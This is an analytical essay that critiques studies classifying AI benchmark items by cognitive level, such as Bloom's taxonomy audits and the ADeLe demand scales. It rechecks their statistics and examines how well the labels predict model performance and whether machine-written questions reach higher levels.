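A language model, CompassJudger-32B-Instruct, labelled the questions. The prompt defined the six levels and four types of knowledge, and instructed the model to reason about each question without solving it and assign exactly one level and one type. The prompt's only worked example labelled the question "What is the capital of France?" as Remember and factual, although the example included a passage that gives the answer, so an examinee would not need to recall it. Because this single example came from the lowest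 level, it may also have biased the model towards low labels.

Zhang and colleagues checked CompassJudger's labels on 800 items against those of two other models and three human experts. Agreement was between 0.90 and 0.97 in every group. But they counted a label as correct if it was at most one level away, and chance alone can produce a high score under that rule. An Apply item that CompassJudger labelled Understand still passed, so the check can't determine whether a benchmark mostly tests understanding or application, which is where the two audits disagree.

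One example from Zhang and colleagues shows a different kind of error. The question describes a teacher who has developed a new class curriculum to improve relations between pupils, and asks which role this demonstrates: researcher, developer of the curriculum, or facilitator of learning. Its label is Create, on the grounds that developing a curriculum involves creating. But the examinee only has to match a description to a term, which is Understand at most. Mistakes of this kind would make Create look more common than it is.

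Zhang and colleagues report the following pattern, which they show in charts without giving percentages:

- Remember and Understand dominate in mathematics, code and commonsense reasoning.
- AGIEval, PutnamBench (university competition maths) and MMLU-Pro+ (a harder version of the MMLU exam) put more weight on Analyze and Evaluate.
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and AGIEval have the most even mix.
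- Hardly any benchmark tests Create, and metacognitive knowledge is nearly absent everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that mathematics benchmarks test mostly recall and basic comprehension is hard to accept. Huber and Niklaus's two annotators and all four of their models put GSM8K at Apply. Zhang and colleagues themselves label calculating a patient's body mass index as Apply, and that is the same sort of work as a school maths problem. In another chart, they plot each benchmark by its average cognitive level and describe the mathematical ones as lying on the right, where the levels are higher.

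Their account of knowledge types is also inconsistent. In the results section, they report a strong emphasis on procedural and factual knowledge and moderate attention to conceptual knowledge. In the conclusion, they say that factual and conceptual knowledge dominate and that procedural knowledge gets limited emphasis. Huber and Niklaus's annotators also disagreed about knowledge types, so the only finding that both audits support is the shortage of metacognitive items.

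### Measuring how evenly a benchmark covers the levels

Zhang and colleagues summarise each benchmark with four indices of balance. Suppose a benchmark's items fall into *n* categories and *pᵢ* is the share in category *i*. Two of the indices are

normalised Shannon index = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The Shannon index is 0 if all the items are in one category and 1 if every category has the same share. The Simpson index is the probability that two items drawn at random with replacement belong to different categories. Its minimum is also 0, but its maximum is 1 − 1/n for n categories, which is 0.833 for six.

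As an example, the people's labels divide the 43 tasks among four levels, with shares of 1/43, 11/43, 15/43 and 16/43. The two empty levels add nothing to either sum. The Shannon index, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is 1.17, and dividing it by ln 6, which is 1.79, gives 0.65. For the Simpson index, the squared shares add up to (1 + 121 + 225 + 256)/1849, or 0.33, and subtracting this from 1 gives 0.67. A benchmark with its items spread evenly over only three levels would also have a Simpson index of 0.67.

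For the other two indices, a lower value means better balance. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the shares are from an even spread. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all categories have equal shares and 1 − 1/n when one of the n categories holds everything. The 43 tasks have a Gini index of 0.52.

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many categories they used, but they probably counted every combination of the six cognitive levels and four types of knowledge, which makes 24. The Gini index can't exceed 0.833 with six categories, and they report 0.933 for GSM8K, which requires at least 15. Their Simpson index for Humanity's Last Exam, 0.847, is also too high for six categories.

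Their figures are therefore not comparable with the values of 0.65 and 0.67 above. However, Huber and Niklaus list both labels for each task, so the indices for the 43 tasks can be recalculated over 24 combinations, though the tasks fall into only nine of them.

| What the index covers | Categories | Shannon | Simpson | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 43 tasks | 6 levels | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
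| The 43 tasks | 24 combinations | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | probably 24 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| AGIEval | probably 24 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| MMLU | probably 24 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | probably 24 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | probably 24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

On that basis, the 43 tasks are about as balanced as MMLU. The comparison is still rough because one row counts tasks and the others count items, and the annotators differ.

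Humanity's Last Exam has the most even mix of cognitive levels of the 23 benchmarks by all four indices, although Zhang and colleagues criticise it for having no theory behind it.

Zhang and colleagues swap two group names between tables, which affects how to read the group averages. They define broad knowledge as MMLU and similar exams, and commonsense reasoning as CommonsenseQA, Xiezhi and three others, but their tables of indices list MMLU and similar exams under commonsense reasoning. Their statement that commonsense reasoning is among the most balanced groups is therefore based on the numbers for MMLU and similar exams.

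A good balance score doesn't show which levels a benchmark covers. If the type of knowledge is constant, a benchmark with half its items at Remember and half at Understand has the same Simpson index as one split evenly between Evaluate and Create. An even spread isn't always desirable either, because a narrow test can measure a narrow skill well. The Simpson index for GSM8K implies that between 71% and 84% of its items share one combination of level and knowledge type. Zhang and colleagues treat such concentration as a defect that makes benchmarks inaccurate, while Huber and Niklaus accept a single total score for a narrow benchmark. Imbalance is more of a problem across all the benchmarks a developer reports, because a level that none of them covers goes untested.

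### Why the audits disagree about recall

The results differ partly because the teams labelled different units, either whole tasks or single questions. If 45 of a task's 100 questions test recall and 55 test analysis, labelling the whole task counts it as Analyze and records no recall, while labelling each question gives 45% recall.

MMLU, which tests 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions, is the clearest case. Its builders divided it by subject, and a subject can contain questions from several cognitive levels. Two invented biology questions show the range:

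- "Which organelle produces most of a cell's ATP?" requires one fact.
- "A mutant plant closes its leaf pores at night but not in a drought. Which signal has it probably stopped responding to?" requires the examinee to compare two situations and work out what differs between them.

Both could appear under college biology, so even a score for that subject alone doesn't reveal whether a model can do more than remember. Huber and Niklaus noticed this when the models labelled samples of 20 items. In almost every other task the labels hardly varied, but in MMLU they did. They left MMLU out of their 43 tasks, although it is one of only two benchmarks that appear in all six model reports. (The other is HumanEval.)

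Because there is little variation in the other tasks, switching from tasks to items would probably change little within the 43. Each team's choice of benchmarks matters more. Huber and Niklaus's sample is 63% BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles mostly contain all the information an examinee needs. They left out MMLU and also TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that two of the model reports use and that would surely have counted as Remember. Zhang and colleagues included no BIG-Bench Hard items in their 23 benchmarks, but they did include MMLU, three variants or relatives of it, and several other large tests of knowledge.

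Both audits include GSM8K, so the choice of benchmarks can't explain their disagreement over it. The cause must be the annotator or the way Zhang and colleagues read their own charts.

Together, the audits suggest that recall is common in broad knowledge exams and rare in reasoning puzzles and maths problems. They don't support a single figure for AI benchmarks in general, because it would depend mostly on how many benchmarks of each kind an auditor picked.

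*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) cites Huber and Niklaus as showing that existing evaluations mostly target Remember and Understand, but those two levels account for only 12 of the 43 tasks in their audit. Zhang and colleagues cite the same audit as showing a marked deficit in analysis, but analysis was its most common level. The audit does support the weaker claim that most tasks are lower-order if Apply is counted as lower-order, as Huber and Niklaus do. Under that split, 27 of the 43 tasks (63%) are lower-order.

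### More recent audits

*Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to classify 1,080 items from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. The paper used its own version of Bloom's taxonomy, which divides the six levels into 106 kinds of task. Gemini placed 66.4% of the items in Analyze and less than 1.1% in Evaluate and Create combined. Forty-five of the 106 kinds of task, such as detecting toxic content or writing dialogue, had no items.

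This matches Huber and Niklaus's finding that the middle levels dominate, and both earlier audits' finding that Create is rare. But the share at Analyze depends heavily on the level assigned to mathematical reasoning, which accounts for 344 of the items. Abootorabi and colleagues count it as Analyze. If annotators put those items at Apply, as Huber and Niklaus's did with GSM8K, the share at Analyze would fall from 66% to about 35%.

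The three audits include no benchmarks released after early 2025, so they don't show which levels the newest benchmarks test. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) covers more recent work, but it sorts research papers instead of benchmark items. Six of its 14 domains of ability appear in fewer than 2% of the papers it analysed, and within a typical domain, nearly all the papers study the same subskill. These results suggest that researchers' attention is uneven, but a count of papers can't show what share of any benchmark requires recall.

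Some benchmark builders avoid the need for an audit by planning the cognitive levels in advance. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) lists several such benchmarks, including SciEval for science, MedBloomEval for clinical medicine and BloomAPR for program repair. Their coverage still varies. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes two for Chinese law. LawBench covers only memorising, understanding and applying legal knowledge, while LexEval adds categories for logical inference, discrimination, generation and ethics.

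A benchmark designed to cover all six levels can still cover them unevenly. BloomBench, by Abootorabi and colleagues, has 7,747 questions about images and includes every level, but 59% of the questions are at the Remember or Understand level and only 6% are at the Apply level.

### Why benchmarks rarely test Create

Creative work is hard to score, which makes it hard to benchmark. Huber and Niklaus discuss two benchmarks that could cover Create. MT-Bench has a writing category, but its scores have no clear upper limit and mainly rank models against each other. In TuringAdvice, a model gives advice on someone's situation, and human judges decide whether the advice is helpful and compare it with advice from people. Even a model that won every comparison could have room to improve. These scores can show that one model writes or advises better than another, but not how close either is to mastering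 the task.

Evaluate can be tested with questions that have correct answers, so accuracy has a maximum of 100%. Huber and Niklaus suggest fact-checking tasks, in which the model decides whether some texts support a claim. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) tests models as judges on 265 hand-labelled items. Because suitable benchmarks already exist, Huber and Niklaus describe the absence of Evaluate as a gap in what developers report.

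Abootorabi and colleagues use multiple-choice questions to get a bounded score for Create. For example, the model chooses the poem ending that best fits the rhyme and the story. They call this "discriminative creativity" and regard it as a prerequisite for producing original work. However, they also write that the model has to *evaluate* the options, and choosing the best of four by given criteria fits the definition of Evaluate more closely. The 685 Create questions in BloomBench therefore measure how well models recognise a good ending, but don't establish that they could write one.

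Benchmarks can test creation better when a computer can check the product. HumanEval requires a working program, and many different programs can pass its tests. PutnamBench requires formal proofs, which software can verify line by line. Both have a clear maximum score and arguably fit Krathwohl's definition of Create. GPT-4o labeled HumanEval as Create, but Huber and Niklaus's human annotators chose Apply, perhaps because most of its programs use standard techniques.

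The shortage of Create items thus depends partly on where annotators draw the line between carrying out a known method and making something new. Benchmark builders can make programming and proof tasks more demanding by setting problems that no standard method solves, and still score the answers automatically. Essays, advice and research plans cannot be scored this way, so someone has to judge their quality.

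## Can demand be rated on several numerical scales instead of one hierarchy?

A cognitive level gives an item one label, even when answering it takes several kinds of work. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate each item on 18 scales. They call the method ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, and its supplement includes a comparison with Bloom's taxonomy.

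The ratings for one of their items, about a 58-year-old man, include 5 for knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for knowledge of natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. An annotator using Bloom's levels would have to give the item a single level, such as Apply.

### The scales and their levels

Each scale runs from 0, no demand, to 5+, very high demand. Unguessability is a separate percentage and doesn't count as a demand.

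| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11 scales) | attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5 scales) | applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
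| Extraneous (2 scales) | atypicality; volume |
| Unguessability (0 to 100%) | the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing |

The cognitive scales come from an earlier list of abilities that drew on human psychology, animal research and AI. That list recorded only whether a task needs an ability, and Zhou and colleagues added the levels. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

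To make levels comparable across scales, they used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer an item at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Formally, an item's level is the lowest l for which a random group of 10^l people would contain at least one person who answers correctly in at least 95% of cases. (The preprint defines it as the highest such l, but a larger group always does at least as well, so the lowest must be intended.) If a share p of people can answer, a group of n contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which reaches 0.95 when p is about 3/n. Level 3 would then cover items that between 0.3% and 3% of people get right.

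This criterion defines the levels by how many people fail, which is difficulty rather than demand. In practice, annotators rate each item by comparing it with written descriptions and examples, not by testing it on thousands of people, so the ratings are still judgements about the task. These judgements don't always match the criterion either. In the Sally–Anne test, a child has to work out where Sally will look for a marble that was moved while she was away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most children pass it by about the age of five.

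They also want the levels to form a ratio scale, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, meaning that the log odds of a correct answer halve when the level doubles. The curves they fit don't have this property. If a model's ability is 4.3 and the curve has a slope of 1, the log odds are 3.3 at level 1, 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4. Little else depends on the ratio claim, and it is safer to read the levels as an ordered scale with roughly equal steps.

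### Why volume, atypicality and guessing are kept apart

Suppose an exercise consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each sum right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes the exercise only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The exercise is much harder than a single addition, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it demands the same quantitative reasoning. They call combining questions in this way amalgamation and consider it a common trick for making benchmarks harder.

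Going from one sum to ten raises an item's rating on the volume scale, which follows the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the item. Ten sums take more work than one, so volume is a demand in the ordinary sense. Rating it separately lets an evaluator see that the extra failures come from length. Webb made a similar distinction when he reserved his Level 4 for long tasks that are also complex.

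Atypicality rates how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, on the internet or in other tests. A model may remember the answer to a very common question, which would make its reasoning look better than it is. Unguessability covers the opposite problem to amalgamation, since answer options make an item easier without changing its subject. A question with four options scores 75%, because a random guess is wrong three times in four, and a good open question scores close to 100%.

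### Rating 16,108 items

Zhou and colleagues collected benchmarks from the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences and from other venues. They kept only benchmarks on which models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75% and whose answers a model could grade. They sampled up to 500 items from each task, for a total of 21,996. They then removed items that GPT-4o flagged as subjective, ambiguous or having a wrong answer key, and items on which two grading models disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This left 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

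GPT-4o also rated the demands. For each scale, it received the item and a rubric that describes each level and gives three example items for it. It reasoned step by step and returned a whole number from 0 to 5. The collection required 289,944 ratings, far too many for human experts, who needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale.

To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues took 50 items for each scale, 900 in all. Three people from a group of five rated each item. All five were co-authors of the paper, so outsiders might agree less. When ratings differed by two levels or more, the raters discussed the item until they agreed, and otherwise the majority decided. The team attributed the disagreements to misread terms, gaps in knowledge, cultural differences and fatigue.

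Agreement among the human raters before discussion averaged 0.83 across the scales, ranging from 0.70 to 0.91. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94. Zhou and colleagues call the second set of figures Spearman correlations in the preprint's results section, but r_WG, a different statistic, in its methods section. They also report the 0.86 as r_WG in the supplement, so that is almost certainly the correct name.

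The name matters because the two statistics measure different things. A Spearman correlation of 0.86 would mean that GPT-4o and the people put items in nearly the same order. The other statistic is

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the raters' levels) / (variance if raters chose all levels equally often)

For six levels, the variance in the denominator is 35/12, or 2.92. Two raters who are one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so an annotator who was one level off on every item would score 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83. Two annotators who picked at random among three neighbouring levels would average 0.77, above the 0.7 that researchers usually regard as good. As with agreement within one level, the score expected by chance depends on how widely the labels are spread. The result suggests that GPT-4o usually picks a level close to the human label, but not that it usually picks the same one.

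The supplement also describes the largest disagreements, in which GPT-4o and the people were at least two levels apart, always in the same direction. It defines these cases as ones where GPT-4o gave the higher level, which would resemble the upward bias that Burgess and colleagues found in biomedical questions. But its discussion of the examples describes GPT-4o's ratings as lower, so the direction is unclear.

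### From demand profiles to a model's abilities

An item's ratings form its demand profile, and a benchmark's profile is the distribution of its items' levels on each scale. To measure a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the level of demand on that scale. An item that is easy on the chosen scale may be very demanding on another, which could distort the plot. For each level l, they therefore use only items rated l on the chosen scale and no higher than l on any other.

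For example, three of their illustrative items are rated 2 for identifying relevant information. A question about a population stays because it has no higher rating on any scale. The item about the 58-year-old man drops out because it is rated 5 for applied sciences, and the third drops out because it has ratings of 3 on other scales.

For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, 3,785 items remain on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences, none of them at level 0 or 1. The model's ability is 4.3, the demand at which a logistic curve fitted to its success rates at the other levels falls to 50%. The model would solve about half the items at that level, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones.

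The model's accuracy across these 3,785 items is 62%. If a benchmark builder added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, accuracy would fall below 40%. The ability score has the advantage that it would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change and the fit gives equal weight to every level with enough items.

Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve, so the published numbers aren't exactly the 50% points. The area is nearly equal to the 50% point when the curve is steep and starts close to 100%. For a 50% point of 4.3, the area is 4.31 with a slope of 1 and 5.1 with a slope of 0.3. The two measures therefore differ more on scales with flat curves, such as knowledge of social sciences, and for weak models.

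The fit also assumes that success falls to zero at level 20, and this assumed point carries half of the total weight. This assumption matters most for the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 and others still solved many items at level 5, so their abilities above 5 are extrapolations. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items that reach the top of the current rubric.

Among 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, estimated abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, and also on identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The last finding is tentative because it rests on only about 300 items.

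### Predicting success from the gaps

Zhou and colleagues use a toy example to show how abilities relate to demands. On four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0.

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Gap | Chance of success from this gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

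Rating demand and ability on several scales lets evaluators predict that a model will fail an item and explain the failure by the scale on which its ability falls short. The explanation also suggests that more of that ability, or a version of the item that demands less of it, would change the outcome. A single accuracy score can't identify the shortfall.

The last column gives the chance of success when the basic IRT formula is applied to each gap separately. Combining the four chances into a single prediction requires a rule. If the lowest one is used, the chance of success is 0.12 and the model should fail. But in the supplement, Zhou and colleagues predict success by averaging the values for all the scales, with an extra term for guessing. Without that term, the ordinary average for the toy item is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.52, so success is more likely than failure under either.

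Of the three kinds of average reported, the one that best separated successes from failures lies between the geometric mean and the ordinary average, and it gives 0.57 for the toy item. This weakens the idea that one missing ability is enough to explain a failure. Part of the problem may be that the average includes scales on which the item has no demand. The model's ability of 2 on the fourth scale raises the average even though the item requires nothing there, and with 18 scales one shortfall affects the average even less.

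### How well the ratings predict results

Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a separate random forest, a standard machine-learning method, for each model. Each forest uses an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

The usual measure of such predictions is AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random item the model solved than to a random item it failed. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the accurate ones. In the "new tasks" and "new benchmarks" columns, the predictor had seen no items from the task or benchmark under test.

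| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The same without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Bloom level | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o's rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
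| Bloom level and difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model (preprint) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The top row has the published figures, which differ from the preprint's by at most 0.001. (Two captions in the supplement apparently swap new tasks and new benchmarks, so the table follows the preprint's order.) The fine-tuned model does as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but its performance drops more on new benchmarks, perhaps because it learned wording peculiar to the benchmarks it had seen. The probabilities predicted from the ratings are also accurate, differing from actual success rates by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new tasks and 3.8 on new benchmarks.

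Bloom levels are poor predictors of whether a model will answer a question correctly. For o1 on new benchmarks, their AUROC is 0.502, which is about chance. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence for their own scales, but those scales give nineteen numbers per item, while Bloom's taxonomy gives one. The taxonomy was also never meant to predict who will fail. If demand and difficulty are different things, one would expect only a weak link between cognitive level and success.

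The simple difficulty rating comes closer to matching the 18 scales. GPT-4o produced it by answering one short question about how difficult it thought the item was. The rating trails the full set of scales by 0.109 on familiar tasks but by only 0.048 on new benchmarks, so a single number provides most of the gain over guessing when predicting results on unfamiliar material. The 18 scales are more useful for explaining the result, since a difficulty of 4 doesn't show whether an item needs medical knowledge or logic.

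Atypicality, volume and unguessability, the extraneous features in the top three rows, predict results better than Bloom levels do. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many features of benchmarks influence success but aren't part of what the benchmarks claim to measure. But removing all three from the predictor lowers its performance by only 0.011 on familiar tasks. Atypicality and volume correlate strongly with many of the cognitive and knowledge scales, so they probably predict well partly because long, unusual items also require more thinking.

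### Which benchmarks measure what they claim

Zhou and colleagues check whether a benchmark has *sensitivity*, meaning items at many levels of the demand it claims to test, and *specificity*, meaning little demand for anything else. Many of the 20 benchmarks lack one or the other:

- The civil service exam questions in AGIEval claim to test logical reasoning, but also make considerable demands on most of the other scales.
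- LiveBench's reasoning section claims to test logical and spatial reasoning and has the same problem.
- TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, cover only a narrow range of demands.
- Date Arithmetic, MCTACO and the GRE and GMAT questions make low demands throughout and may be too easy.

MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of levels but mixes many demands. Most items in the whole collection are rated 0 for modelling other minds and for spatial reasoning, so current benchmarks barely test either.

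Low specificity matters mainly when a benchmark's unintended demands vary along with the intended ones. Any logic question written in words requires reading, which does no harm if every item requires about the same amount. If reading and logical demands rise together, however, either could cause a falling score. The finding on the time benchmarks is also indirect, because none of the 18 scales is for reasoning about time. Their items are similar in general demands, but a specialised scale might still separate them.

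### Do the scales depend on which models are tested?

Ordinary IRT estimates abilities and difficulties together, so adding a new generation of models can change both. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies, published months apart, that looked for the basic abilities behind language models' scores; one found three and the other found one. ADeLe avoids this problem because GPT-4o rates the items without access to any model's answers, and ADeLe estimates each model's ability from that model's answers alone. The conclusion of the *Nature* version, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, lists "overfitting to specific populations of benchmarks and AI systems" among the problems the method addresses.

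The claim is correct in a narrow sense, because testing a sixteenth model would leave the other 15 profiles unchanged. But the models available at the time influenced the choice of items. Zhou and colleagues left out benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored 75% or more, and items on which the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers.

The abilities also depend on the mix of items, although copying hard items doesn't change them. Suppose a model solves 80% of the level-4 science items that need no calculation and 20% of those that do. If 30% of the level-4 items need calculation, it solves 62% of them overall. If 70% do, it solves 38%, and its ability in science falls below 4 although its knowledge is the same. Removing items with higher demands on other scales doesn't prevent this, because the calculation may also be at level 4. According to the supplement, the method does depend on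 how the scales correlate in the collection.

There is some evidence that this dependence is mild. When Zhou and colleagues removed most of the near-duplicates, leaving 6,179 items, the ability profiles were nearly the same. However, the remaining items came from the same 20 benchmarks. A stronger test would estimate a model's abilities from two separate sets of benchmarks and compare the profiles.

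### Overlapping scales and a model as annotator

Most pairs of scales have low or moderate correlations, but the scale for forming concepts and abstractions is strongly related to logical reasoning and the metacognitive scales, with two correlations above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues argue that two scales are distinct if someone could write an item that is high on one and low on the other, even if benchmarks rarely contain such items. That is a good reason to keep separate definitions, but it doesn't help to measure the abilities separately. If nearly all the items require both logic and abstraction, a model that is weak at logic but strong at abstraction would look much the same as one that is strong at logic but weak at abstraction.

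Prediction with only six of the 19 features is almost as good as with all of them, with an AUROC of 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks. But the most useful scales differ between model families, so a short list chosen for today's models could leave out scales that matter for later ones.

The reliance on GPT-4o is a more obvious worry, because it rated the demands, helped to filter and grade the items, and was one of the 15 models tested. Its results were also the easiest to predict. A model might rate an item as demanding only because it finds the item hard itself. To test this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other annotators.

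| Annotator | Agreement with people (r_WG) | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.838 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.835 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.803 | 0.714 |

GPT-4o remained the most predictable model when either of the other models was the annotator, so its own ratings don't explain the result. The filter might explain it, because it removed only items on which GPT-4o's answers were hard to grade. Reassuringly, ratings from a much smaller model with weaker agreement still predict well.

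Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o failed more often on items where its ratings differed from the people's. The average correlation over the 18 scales was −0.06, which they read as little or no association. But positive and negative values cancel in this average. The correlations range from −0.35 to 0.38, and five exceed 0.28 in size. With 50 items per scale, about one would be that large by chance, so the test doesn't rule out a connection on some scales. Also, all three annotators are language models, so they could share a bias that swapping one for another wouldn't reveal.

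### Linking items to abilities with IRT

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026, not the Zhang team that audited 23 benchmarks) also breaks a score into many abilities but stays closer to traditional testing. It defines 35 abilities for mathematics. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra or geometry, and others are cognitive processes adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, such as critical reasoning and multi-step problem solving.

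A table called a Q-matrix has a row for each item and a column for each ability, with a 1 where the item needs the ability and a 0 where it doesn't. A language model proposed the abilities and filled in the table. Experts reviewed the whole list of abilities but checked only a random 10% of the entries. A second table records which items each of 41 models answered correctly. Multidimensional IRT, the version with several abilities per examinee, estimates the remaining parameters from the two tables.

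For each item, the method computes

x = q × (ability − difficulty) × discrimination

separately for every ability, where q is the 0 or 1 from the Q-matrix. Suppose an item needs the second and third of three abilities, so q is (0, 1, 1). A model has abilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the item's difficulties are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and its discrimination is 0.5. Then x is (0, −0.15, 0.25). The 0.9 has no effect, because the item doesn't need that ability. A small neural network turns these values into a probability of success, with a constraint that a higher ability can never lower it.

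This avoids the problem in ADeLe's averaging formula, where scales on which an item makes no demand raise the prediction. But the Q-matrix records only whether an item needs an ability, not how much of it, so a one-line equation and an olympiad problem can have the same row. Only their difficulties then distinguish them, and those are estimated from the models' answers. The estimated abilities and difficulties therefore depend on the 41 models, which ADeLe was designed to avoid.

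Zhang, Gong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 for unseen items within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. Their three benchmarks are all in mathematics, whereas ADeLe's predictor, whose figures look worse, had to generalize across tasks as different as law exams and chemical reactions.

The evidence that the abilities are real is weaker. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the estimates correlate strongly with accuracy on the items that need the ability, in at least two of the three benchmarks. Since the estimates come from those same answers, this mostly checks that the fit worked. Comparing estimates from different benchmarks is more informative. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, 14 have correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks, and the median correlation is 0.66.

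Ability estimates could match across benchmarks simply because strong models are better at everything. In that case, a model's estimated algebra ability on one benchmark would match both its estimated algebra ability and its estimated geometry ability on another. The estimates would support 35 separate abilities only if each ability correlated more strongly with itself across benchmarks than with the other 34.

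## Do machine-written questions ask mostly for recall?

The audits of existing benchmarks found few items at the upper cognitive levels. A benchmark builder can have a language model write more of them. However, *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a study of graduate nursing education, describes a common assumption among teachers that a model will produce little beyond recall questions.

The assumption that machine-written questions ask mostly for recall combines three claims: that models write lower-order questions unless asked for higher-order ones, that they do so more than human writers, and that their questions are easier. Difficulty is separate from the kind of thinking a question requires, so the third claim could be true even if models wrote only analysis questions.

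### Asking a model for a particular level

Early studies mostly tested whether a model could write questions at a level named in the prompt. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Elkins and colleagues concluded in 2023 that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, helped teachers most with lower-order questions. In 2024 they found that quizzes written by GPT-3.5 were as good as teachers' own, and that evaluators preferred the ones from a prompt based on Bloom's levels. Scaria and colleagues (2024) tested five models with five kinds of prompt, and concluded that a well-designed prompt could produce good questions across the levels. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

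Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *From Memorization to Creation*, with 20,700 questions in computer science, school mathematics and social science. They showed six models an existing question and asked for a new one on the same topic and at the same level. Five of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so leading models may do better.

The main results come from computer science, where each model received about 1,400 questions under two prompts. One prompt told the model to work out the original question's topic and level before writing a new question, and the other stated the topic and level. Both prompts mentioned Bloom's taxonomy and included a sample question, so the experiment can't show which levels models choose by default.

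Three OpenAI models then labelled the new questions by majority vote. Depending on which model wrote the questions, 32% to 40% matched the intended level under the first prompt and 36% to 58% under the second. Wang and colleagues divide the mismatches into three kinds and report each kind's share of the mismatches. The table converts these figures into shares of all usable questions, averaged over the six models.

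| Level of the new question | Model infers the level | Prompt names the level |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 36% | 47% |
| One level too high or too low | 21% | 17% |
| Two or more levels too high | 31% | 31% |
| Two or more levels too low | 12% | 6% |

Naming the level in the prompt produced more matches and halved the large downward misses, but large upward jumps were equally common under both prompts. Wang and colleagues write that naming the level amplifies the upward bias because upward jumps make up a larger share of the misses, but that share grew only because there were fewer misses overall.

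The abstract makes the same mistake when it credits the second prompt with an 11.53% increase in higher-order questions from one model, InternLM3. That figure is the increase in large upward jumps as a share of the model's misses. As a share of all its questions, these jumps rose only about one point, from 36% to 37%.

If the new questions had landed on the six levels at random, about 27% would have been two or more levels too high and 30% two or more too low. By comparison, the models' large misses were unusually one-sided, mainly because so few were too low.

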